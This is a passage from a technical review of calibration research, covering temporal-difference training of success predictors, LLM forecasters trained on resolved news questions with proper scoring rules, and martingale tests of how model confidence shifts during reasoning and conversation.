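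To train this component, they split the recorded scenes into two halves and fit a predictor to each. Each predictor then labels the half it did not learn from, so it can't have memorised how the runs in those scenes ended. The final predictor learns from all of these labels, a method known as cross-fitting. The labels use λ = 0.8, so the run's own outcome still contributes directly, with more weight for scenes near the end of the run.

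Li and colleagues prove that the true success probabilities are the only fixed point of this training, meaning the only predictions that training would return unchanged if the labels were computed from them. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the label is the outcome itself, so with enough data the last prediction is correct. The label for the step before combines the outcome with a correct later probability, so by the tower property its average is also correct. The same argument applies to each earlier step.

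The proof assumes the Markov property, which means that the current observation and the planned action contain everything the past could reveal about success. This assumption fails when a damaged gripper has gone out of view. Cross-fitting doesn't help, because the gripper is missing from both predictors' inputs.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of training the component for one controller, Fast-WAM, in a simulator. They measured calibration on 5,000 runs in which the agent never took over, because after a takeover there is no way to tell whether the controller would have succeeded alone. They also collected 1,000 pairs of actions from the same starting state, one leading to success and the other to failure, and checked how often the component preferred the successful one.

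| Training | Expected calibration error | Correct choice between two actions | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference, cross-fitted | 3.1% | 86.7% | 13.8% |
| Temporal-difference, no split | 8.7% | 81.9% | 22.8% |
| Final outcomes only | 6.8% | 72.4% | 36.2% |

Without the split, temporal-difference training was better than outcome training at choosing between actions but worse calibrated. We would expect the first result from Cheikhi and Russo's theory of comparisons, and the second is consistent with memorised outcomes leaking into the labels. Cross-fitting improved both action choice and calibration, and it cut the share of missed failures to well under half the figure for outcome training.

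The low calibration error is less informative than the test with pairs. Fast-WAM succeeds in about 78% of tidy scenes and 2% of scenes with random changes. A component that could only tell the two kinds of scene apart would be perfectly calibrated if it output 78% for one and 2% for the other, but it would have to guess between two actions in the same scene.

TDQC improved most Brier scores without any split, which is consistent with these results because a Brier score can improve even when calibration gets worse. How much a network overfits will also depend on its size and the number of recorded scenes.

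Engineers can also correct the predictions after training. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan, 2025) describes a method that builds a correction table from the next step's labels instead of from outcomes. If predictions of 20% are followed by labels that average 30%, the method replaces 20% with 30%. It then repeats the process, because correcting the predictions also changes the labels. In the gripper example it would make no correction, because A's prediction of 10% is followed by B's 10%.

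### Patients, engines and trucks

Survival analysis estimates how long until an event such as a death or an engine failure. Maystre and Russo brought temporal-difference learning to this field in 2022. If a patient has a 5% chance of dying in the tenth month from now, then next month, the estimated chance of dying in the ninth month from then should average 5% among patients who started in the same condition. Their method labels all the data using the current model, fits the model to those labels until it stops improving, and then computes new labels.

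Repeated fitting is slow with large datasets and neural networks. Updating the labels after every training step is faster but can make training unstable. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (Vargas Vieyra and Frossard, 2024) stabilises training with a target network, a copy of the model used to compute the labels, as TDQC does. In this paper, the copy moves a fraction *τ* of the way towards the current model after each step, so *τ* = 1 means no delay.

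The length of the delay strongly affects the Brier score. In simulated sequences of up to 100 steps, the score averaged over time was 0.199 with no delay and 0.172 with *τ* = 0.1. With *τ* = 0.01 it rose to 0.285, because the copy had fallen so far behind that its labels were out of date.

Vargas Vieyra and Frossard also compared their method with ordinary training on data about aircraft engines, trucks and users of a music service, and on one simulated dataset. They compared Brier scores in 34 cases, with predictions made at different times and for different periods ahead. With one standard model, the delayed method scored best in 27 cases and ordinary training in 5. With a more powerful model, the delayed method scored best in 21 and ordinary training in 11, including 7 of the 9 on trucks. Stable labels also did well on the small datasets used to test Maystre and Russo's original method,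 where the slow version, which keeps its labels fixed while the model learns, was the best overall.

### What happens without an outcome

All these methods use observed outcomes at the end of the chain. TDQC trains its last prediction on whether the robot succeeded, and Judgment-in-the-Loop does the same. The survival methods use recorded deaths and failures. For a patient who was still alive when the study ended, the target network's survival estimate partly fills in for the unobserved months.

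Without outcomes, consistency from one step to the next doesn't set the scale of the predictions or connect them to the right event. A network that outputs 10% at every step of every run is perfectly consistent, and so is one that always outputs 50%. Predictions that vary have the same problem. Suppose situation A leads equally often to two situations with risks of 20% and 60%, so A's risk is 40%. If the network halved all three predictions, A's 20% would still be the average of 10% and 30%. The predictions could even be consistent probabilities of a different event, such as the run ending with the arm on the left.

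Missing data can cause the same failure in one part of the record. Suppose the data contain a step from A to C but nothing that happened after C. Giving both a risk of 1% fits the data exactly, and so does giving both 90%. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that when such data are missing, predictions can be perfectly consistent and still have arbitrarily large errors. A correct estimate for A will also look inconsistent if the estimate for C is wrong. Small differences between successive confidences are therefore weak evidence of accuracy, even across the whole record.

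If the last label in the chain is another judgment, that judgment's errors carry over to the earlier estimates. For example, if a car trained its estimate at 80 metres on its estimate at 60, and so on down to 15 metres, any mistake remaining at 15 metres would spread to every earlier estimate.

Temporal-difference training doesn't need an outcome for every run, however. If an operator stops a robot when it reaches B, nobody knows how the run would have ended, so outcome training can't use it. Temporal-difference training can still label the steps that led to B with B's 10% risk, which it learned from other runs. The label is sound if B includes everything that affects the risk, but not if the operator stopped the robot because of a damaged gripper that B doesn't include.

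## Do language models become better calibrated when scored on resolved predictions?

Newspapers report new outcomes every day, whereas a robot has to finish a task to produce one. To train a language model on these outcomes, researchers show it what people knew on a past date, ask about a later event, and score its probability against what happened. As long as the event is more recent than the model's original training data, the model can't remember the answer.

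### Learning from old news

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells such training data. A program freezes a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and writes yes-or-no questions about the following days or weeks. The model in training, Qwen3-32B, reads articles from before the cutoff, reasons in writing and states a probability. The resolver is a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads later news and decides whether the event happened. The resolver never receives the forecasts, and training doesn't change it. The researchers discard questions that the resolver can't resolve with high confidence.

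The reward is based on the logarithmic score. The model answers each question four times. Training makes an answer and the reasoning that led to it more likely if the answer scored above the average of the four, and less likely if it scored below. A lucky guess can score well on a single question, but over many questions the model earns the most by reporting honest probabilities, because the score is proper.

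Turtel and colleagues trained the model on 5,120 questions. They tested it on 500 more from the same program and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, generated questions | ECE, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
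| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On both tests, the untrained model did hardly better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. After training, it beat a model seven times its size. An earlier study, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), reported a score of 0.190 on other questions by combining seven training runs.

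Part of the gain may come from learning that most events in such questions don't happen. The paper doesn't report how often the answer was yes. In a later dataset that the company built with the same procedure, the answer was yes for 28.5% of the test questions, so always answering 28.5% would score 0.204. If the share was similar here, the trained model's 0.198 on the generated questions is only slightly better than giving every question the same probability.

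A correction table might also have achieved much of the gain without retraining. It would remove the calibration part of the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, and so is at least the square of the ECE. For the untrained model on Metaculus, that part is at least 0.047, while training improved the score by 0.068 in total. A table would help less on new questions, because one fitted to 293 cases would partly fit random variation in them. Still, a fair test of training should include a comparison with a table. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for this comparison, with the same data, model and computing budget for both methods.

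The labels also depend on how accurately Gemini reads the news. Turtel and colleagues rightly argue that its mistakes add noise but can't reward the model for pleasing the resolver. However, as with any resolver, wrongly marking some events as having happened would keep the model from learning very low probabilities.

### Confidence in an open answer

Models learn slowly from yes-or-no questions because bad reasoning often gets the right answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead used open questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. One language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 news articles, and another filtered them down to 52,183. Over 40% of the questions selected at one stage contained their own answer, and a model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions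 got worse at forecasting.

The model OpenForecaster gives one answer and a probability *q* that it is right. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² plus one extra point, and a wrong answer scores −*q*². The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so the expected score is still highest when *q* is the true chance that the answer is right.

Without the extra point, the model gained little by guessing. If its best answer has a 10% chance of being right and it reports 10% confidence, it earns 0.01 on average, compared with zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With the extra point, the same guess earns 0.11 on average, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

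Rewarding only right answers made the model badly overconfident. Its Brier-type score fell below zero, the score a model would get by always stating 0% confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that a right-or-wrong reward is the same for a confident error and a cautious guess. Adding a confidence term helps only if the term is a proper score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes two recent rewards that aren't proper scores, including one based on the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy.

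OpenForecaster, which has 8 billion parameters, got a better Brier score on 302 test questions than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times as large. OpenForecaster's forecasts on related questions also contradicted each other somewhat less often.

### Same optimum, different forecasters

All proper scores reward the true probability most, but they weight errors differently. To test whether the choice of score matters, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 news questions, changing only the score. The spherical score is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), where *p* is the forecast probability. Of the two beta scores, Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. The table shows results on 965 test questions.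 Forecasting 28.5% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.204.

| Score used as reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The models differ because training stops before any of them reaches the optimum, and the score influences which errors training corrects first. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question, 1% and 5%, and the event happens. Their logarithmic scores differ by 1.61, four times the difference between the scores for 40% and 60%. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.08, less than half the 0.20 difference for 40% and 60%. Training with the logarithmic score therefore puts much more weight on getting small probabilities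 right.

Beta(8,8), the extreme case, gives errors on forecasts near 10% less than a thousandth of the weight it gives errors on forecasts near 50%. Most of the events in these questions didn't happen, so many good forecasts are low. The model trained on this score was hardly better calibrated than the untrained one.

The other differences are less certain because the main comparison had only one training run per score. When the researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance changed from seed to seed. The kind of error differed more consistently, with the model trained on the Brier score using more information about the outcome and the model trained on the logarithmic score making forecasts with less random variation. Low variation is useful to a system that acts on a single estimate, but a system that averages several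 estimates can remove much of the variation itself.

The training algorithm can also spoil a proper score. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division changes which probability the model learns. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's answers are all close to 10%. The Brier penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Near 10%, the first changes nine times as fast as the second, so rewards vary nine times as much when the event happens. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, which leaves each case where the event happens with only a ninth of the influence it should have. Training then pushes the model toward odds of 1:81 instead of 1:9, a probability of about 1.2%. The distortion grows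 as the answers move down.

In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation made forecasts too extreme and worsened both the Brier and the logarithmic score. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the outcome the model rated most likely occurred, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues both left the division out.

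### Larger models and models that search

Later work in 2026 trained stronger models, some of which could look for their own evidence. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions and reported the results in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. A constant forecast based on the previous tournament's rate of yes answers earned 22.3, so the model had learned much more than the base rate. The model could use Mantic's forecasting tools and research that other agents had gathered in advance. Without these, training added only 3 points instead of 7.

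Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for news itself. They used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket and had the model forecast most of them on several dates. They scored every forecast on the final outcome rather than on the next forecast. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, so it can reach 2 and isn't comparable with the figures above. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. The untrained model scored 0.731 and the trained one 0.626, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The market was still much better. On (geometric) average, the trained model gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the market did.

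Most of the improvement came from using evidence better, not from finding better evidence. Ye and colleagues gave the articles each model had found to both models. When both read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Replacing the untrained model's articles with the trained model's improved a model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. They also retrained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, which improved its Brier score from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened it from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. One likely reason for the mixed results is that this method teaches a model to use articles it is given, and the retrained model searched less than before.

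Better calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller searching agent on 2,113 Polymarket questions, and its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128. They report that it finished ahead of four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5. But its Brier score was 0.254 and Opus's was 0.256, both slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded any that market prices implied were nearly settled. Better forecasts were still possible, since the market's own prices scored 0.189.

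None of these studies trained one of the strongest current models, which may have less to gain from such training. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 11.3 points in summer 2024.

### Will this attempt succeed?

An agent's predictions of its own success resolve within minutes, and the environment supplies the outcome. Hathidara used these outcomes to train the step-by-step confidence of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B.

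Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts at household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table shows the AUC for distinguishing steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones.

| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step position and output length only | Trained confidence, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
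| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The third column is a control that predicts success from the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output, without using the stated confidence. In two environments it does better than the trained model's confidence. As in the LIBERO simulator, an attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. An agent could therefore get a good AUC just by lowering its confidence as time passes, which would give an operator no new information. The last column shows the AUC after removing whatever position and length can predict from the confidence. The trained model's adjusted AUC is well above chance in all three environments, whereas the untrained model's was close to 0.5.

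In live training on ALFWorld, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, mostly because the agents learned how rarely they succeed. Failed attempts are longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones, but the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. Always stating 5.7% would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents also got somewhat better at telling which steps belonged to successful attempts. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, depending on the version of the reward.

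An agent can be perfectly calibrated just by knowing which tasks are hard, as with the tidy and randomly changed scenes in Fast-WAM's simulator. No one can then tell from its confidence when an attempt at an easier task is going wrong.

Hathidara separated the two abilities by comparing tasks by their average confidence, and then comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the first three steps on ALFWorld, the AUC between tasks rose from 0.83 before training to 0.85–0.90 afterwards, although only one of the four versions of the reward produced a clear gain. The AUC within tasks showed no detectable change, at 0.61 before training and 0.59–0.66 afterwards, but this comparison is imprecise because at most 20 tasks had both successes and failures. The clearest change was that the agent recognised hard tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment,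 the AUC over all attempts rose from 0.56 to 0.64–0.70.

An operator could therefore use this agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but not to decide when to stop an attempt that is going wrong. The TextWorld results were slightly more encouraging, because the AUC within tasks rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt.

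The choice of score made little difference to ranking. On WebShop, six rewards gave AUCs between 0.82 and 0.88. One of them, the absolute difference, is not a proper score and can cause miscalibration, which AUC doesn't measure.

### Is a model's own record special?

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that a model has private knowledge of its own abilities. The researchers trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each of the two would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When they saw only the question, the two models were about equally good at predicting Llama's results, and also at predicting Qwen's. In one comparison, 77.6% of Llama's predictions and 78.2% of Qwen's were right. When they also saw the answers given, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knows more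 of the correct answers.

The record of past answers was more useful than any self-knowledge for predicting whether a model's answer was correct. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined graded answers of eight models. Its predictions of correctness were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than those of eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's answers. It was also better calibrated on Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never seen, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.017, compared with 0.026 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

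Sharing records works partly because language models tend to find the same questions hard. Engineers could therefore give a new model a calibrated predictor before the model has much of a record. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) also found that a separate confidence model, built at one stage of a language model's training, still worked at other stages, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.12. The confidence model was less reliable for some language models trained in a different way. Records may be harder to share between robots, whose mistakes also depend on their own cameras and wheels.

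### Does the calibration carry over?

Training on news questions can improve calibration on questions that aren't about the future. After its forecasting training, OpenForecaster was better calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of difficult exam questions. Chandak and colleagues suggest using this to reduce false statements, for example by substituting "I do not know" for any answer with a confidence below 10%.

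The format of the questions can matter more than their subject. In another experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 open questions and another on 20,000 yes-or-no questions. Training on open questions raised the score on open forecasts from −0.009 to 0.086 but didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on yes-or-no questions improved the Metaculus forecasts but raised the score on open forecasts only to 0.004. Training on 10,000 of each improved both.

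Results for other kinds of confidence training are also mixed. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trained models on either mathematics or programming, and its method remained better calibrated than other methods when tested on the other subject. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a calibrator on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the best version trained directly on GAIA. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found no stable benefit from transferring what it had learned between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

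Corrections can also transfer in only one direction. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections learned on a set of school mathematics problems improved calibration on a harder set, but corrections learned on the harder set generally made calibration worse on the easier one. We would expect this if corrections learned on harder problems lower confidence too much on easy ones.

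A predictor's ability to rank answers seems to carry over to new datasets better than its probabilities do. When Xiao and colleagues tested their MMLU predictor on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it separated right from wrong answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUC of 0.896 against 0.895. But it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 against 0.023. A correction curve fitted to 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031.

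## What do changes of confidence reveal before the outcome is known?

A forecaster's revisions can show that something is wrong with its estimates before anyone learns the outcome. For example, if a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election, but its expected estimate for next week is 70%, its estimate should be 70% now.

Under the martingale property, the average of a forecaster's next probability, given everything it knows now, must equal its present probability. This follows from the tower property. Single changes can still be large, and a forecaster may know that a big one is coming on election night, but it can't know the direction. If a car gives a shape a 35% chance of being a pedestrian, that estimate can be expected to move to 95% or 5% as the car gets closer, provided the two values, weighted by their probabilities, average 35%.

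If shapes first given a 35% chance of being pedestrians later averaged 50%, the early and later estimates would be inconsistent. Engineers couldn't tell from that alone whether the early estimate was too low or the later ones too high. They also have to include every shape that started at 35% in the average. For actual pedestrians, a perfect forecaster's confidence rises from 35% to an average of 86%, so engineers who checked only those shapes would find a fault where there is none.

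### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the martingale property to test whether a forecaster changes its mind too much or too little. The paper measures the uncertainty of a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. If the forecaster's probabilities are sound, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. If every forecast also ends at 0% or 100%, average movement equals the starting uncertainty.

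The proof takes one line. For a change from *a* to *b*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*b* − *a*)² − [*a*(1 − *a*) − *b*(1 − *b*)] = (2*a* − 1)(*a* − *b*).

The forecaster already knows *a*, and *b* averages *a*, so the right-hand side averages zero.

If a forecaster's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and finally 1.0, the squared changes are 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.04. Their sum, called movement, is 0.33, while uncertainty falls by only 0.25. Movement is 32% larger than the fall in uncertainty, but this doesn't prove the forecaster is unsound, because sound forecasters produce such paths too. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads, starting at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero, with movement of 0.06. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0%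 or 100%, with movement of 0.31. Only the average movement, 0.19, has to match the starting uncertainty.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that a sound forecaster who starts at 50% has a total movement above 2.69 at most 5% of the time, whatever the evidence. Their numerical work suggests that the real limit is about 1.3, which is still four times the movement in the example. Too little movement on a single path never proves a fault. For example, if any gaffe would make a politician lose, each day without one makes a win slightly more likely, so the forecast can rise from 50% to certainty with almost no total movement.

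Averages over many independent paths are more informative. Suppose the excess has a standard deviation of 0.2 across paths. An average excess of 0.08 is then less than one standard error with five paths, but four standard errors with 100.

Average movement greater than the fall in uncertainty suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets what it knew. Less movement suggests that it underreacts, or reads new evidence as support for what it already believes. In a tournament where more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was on average 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. For prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the two were nearly equal once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

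The test works for probabilities because they have a fixed scale. A robot's estimate of a distance can jump back and forth by any amount without breaking the rule, unless the robot also states a variance. In that case, the average squared change in the estimate should equal the average fall in the variance.

### Reasoning without new evidence

A language model can become more or less convinced as it reasons in writing. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether these changes are predictable in *Martingale Score*. They fitted a straight line that predicts each change in belief from the belief before it, and they call its slope the Martingale Score. The martingale property requires a slope of zero. With a slope of 0.1, a belief of 80% rises on average by six points more than a belief of 20% does, so beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. The researchers call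 this belief entrenchment.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three different system prompts. The models made forecasts, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for papers. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed clearly from zero.

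On forecasting questions, setups with larger slopes also had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly better than always answering 50% would get, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a worse score. He and colleagues didn't find this relation for paper acceptance, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. The forecasting result is a correlation across setups, most of which did little better than guessing, so it doesn't show that less entrenchment would make a model more accurate.

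It is also unclear whose beliefs the score measures. GPT-4o, as an independent observer, read each piece of reasoning and gave its own probability after every step. Other judge models and two people mostly agreed with it (correlations between 0.72 and 0.88). That is good evidence that readers find the text increasingly one-sided, but weaker evidence about the confidence of the model that wrote it.

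Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly from the model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, and recorded the probability of each option before each answer. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although they should have stayed constant because the model received no new evidence.

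Kim and colleagues reduced this drift by drawing "seed" answers from separate, ordinary runs and putting them in the prompt. They also reduced it by fine-tuning the model to match its early probabilities to its own later ones. This fine-tuning resembles temporal-difference learning, except that the chain of estimates doesn't end in an outcome. The table shows results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. The Brier score here adds up the errors for all the options.

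| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 78% | 0.107 | 0.345 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.330 |

In the second row, the model's answers became stable but were much worse than the one it would have given straight away, so stability alone is not a reason to trust a belief. Fine-tuning with five seeds gave the best calibration here, but on a set of science exam questions the fine-tuned model with one seed had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.194, worse than the 0.125 for an ordinary answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound beliefs but doesn't ensure calibration.

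### Agents that receive new data

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied five models that do get new evidence, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemistry and protein experiments over ten rounds, and after each round they received the results, taken from tables of existing measurements. GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best combination.

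Such readings contain errors, and the errors look like overreaction. If the judge's reading of a belief is five points too high, the next reading will on average be five points lower, even if the agent hasn't changed its mind. Reading errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the movement at every step. With a typical error of five points, that is 0.005 per step, so 50 steps add 0.25, which is as much as a sound forecaster starting at 50% should show in total, on average. The errors also give a rational agent a negative Martingale Score.

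Akke and colleagues correct the slope by bringing in the reading from one round earlier:

corrected slope = covariance(next change, previous reading) / covariance(current reading, previous reading).

The error in the previous reading affects neither the current reading nor the next change, so it drops out on average. For movement, a reading error pushes one change up and the following change down, or the reverse. The size of the errors was estimated from these reversals, and their effect was subtracted. In a test of the method on a simulated ideal agent with noise added to its beliefs, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002. Excess movement went from 0.024 per step to −0.001 after correction.

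Even after correction, the models overreacted in every round, whether the task used full chemical names, used generic labels, or didn't mention chemistry at all. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. The correction for movement can understate overreaction, because it would also remove a real overreaction that the agent reversed one round later. A judge may also find it hard to separate what an agent believes from what it plans to try. An agent that tests one solvent now and saves another for the next round could appear to have changed its mind.

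One study found entrenchment and the other overreaction. Noise can't easily explain the difference, because independent reading errors push the slope down, and He and colleagues found positive slopes without any correction. Akke and colleagues point out that the earlier models had only their own reasoning to go on, whereas theirs received a few noisy results. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people also overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. The two studies also used different generations of models, so it would be rash to assume that a given system errs in either direction without testing it.

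### Confidence drift in conversation

A model's confidence can change during a conversation even when nobody has given it new evidence. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether models become more confident when they see their own earlier answers. The study was preregistered, so its hypotheses were fixed before data collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. As a control, each model answered the same question five times in fresh conversations.

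The main hypothesis, that confidence would rise, failed. Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 and Gemini's by 0.1, but neither increase was statistically significant. Nearly all of Claude's drop came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell by 9.4 points. However, each model answered only 15 questions in this part of the study, five of them open-ended.

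The study's calibration figures are weak evidence. In the control, Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.327 the first time it was given the questions to 0.005 the second time. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement that the model's own earlier answers prevent. But nothing carries over between fresh conversations, so the model can't have improved with repetition. The drop more likely comes from the scoring or the small sample.

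The evidence on pressure from users is stronger. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured ECE separately at each turn of a conversation. Three small open models answered factual questions, and a simulated user then tried to talk them out of their answers with randomly chosen persuasive messages. The paper derived confidence from the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions, with MTCal, the paper's remedy, in the last column.

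| Questions | ECE, first turn | ECE, second turn | ECE, second turn, with MTCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.4% | 26.4% | 2.3% |
| SciQ | 7.3% | 21.6% | 6.4% |
| Natural Questions | 24.1% | 35.0% | 6.1% |

After the user's message, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one far more often than the reverse, and it became overconfident. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, its answer had changed from right to wrong.

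MTCal is a small network that takes the language model's internal state as input and outputs a confidence. To train it, the researchers grouped the answers at each turn by their original confidence and calculated the share of right answers in each group. The network learned to output that share. Each turn had to be grouped separately because errors at different turns can cancel out when the turns are pooled. A version trained on pooled turns still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 21.3% at the second turn on TriviaQA.

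Zhang and colleagues also used the calibrated confidence to choose the words of later answers, keeping the first turn's candidates as options. This kept accuracy fairly stable under pressure. Both methods need access to the model's internal state, which the developers of closed models don't provide. MTCal was trained on conversations in which the user objected whether or not the answer was right. Real users may object more often to wrong answers, in which case a changed answer would deserve more confidence than MTCal gives it.

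### When the later judgment is the worse one

A later judgment is more accurate than an earlier one only if it has gained more from evidence than it has lost to drift. Let *q* be the right probability given all the evidence at the later time, and let *v* be the average squared gap between the later judgment and *q*. If the earlier judgment was right for its time, then

earlier Brier score − later Brier score = variance of *q* − *v*.

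For the shapes at 35%, the variance of *q* is 0.18. The view from 15 metres would still be the better judgment even if its typical error were 40 points, because 0.4² is 0.16, which is less than 0.18. When a user only insists and adds no evidence, the variance of *q* is zero, so any drift makes the later judgment worse.

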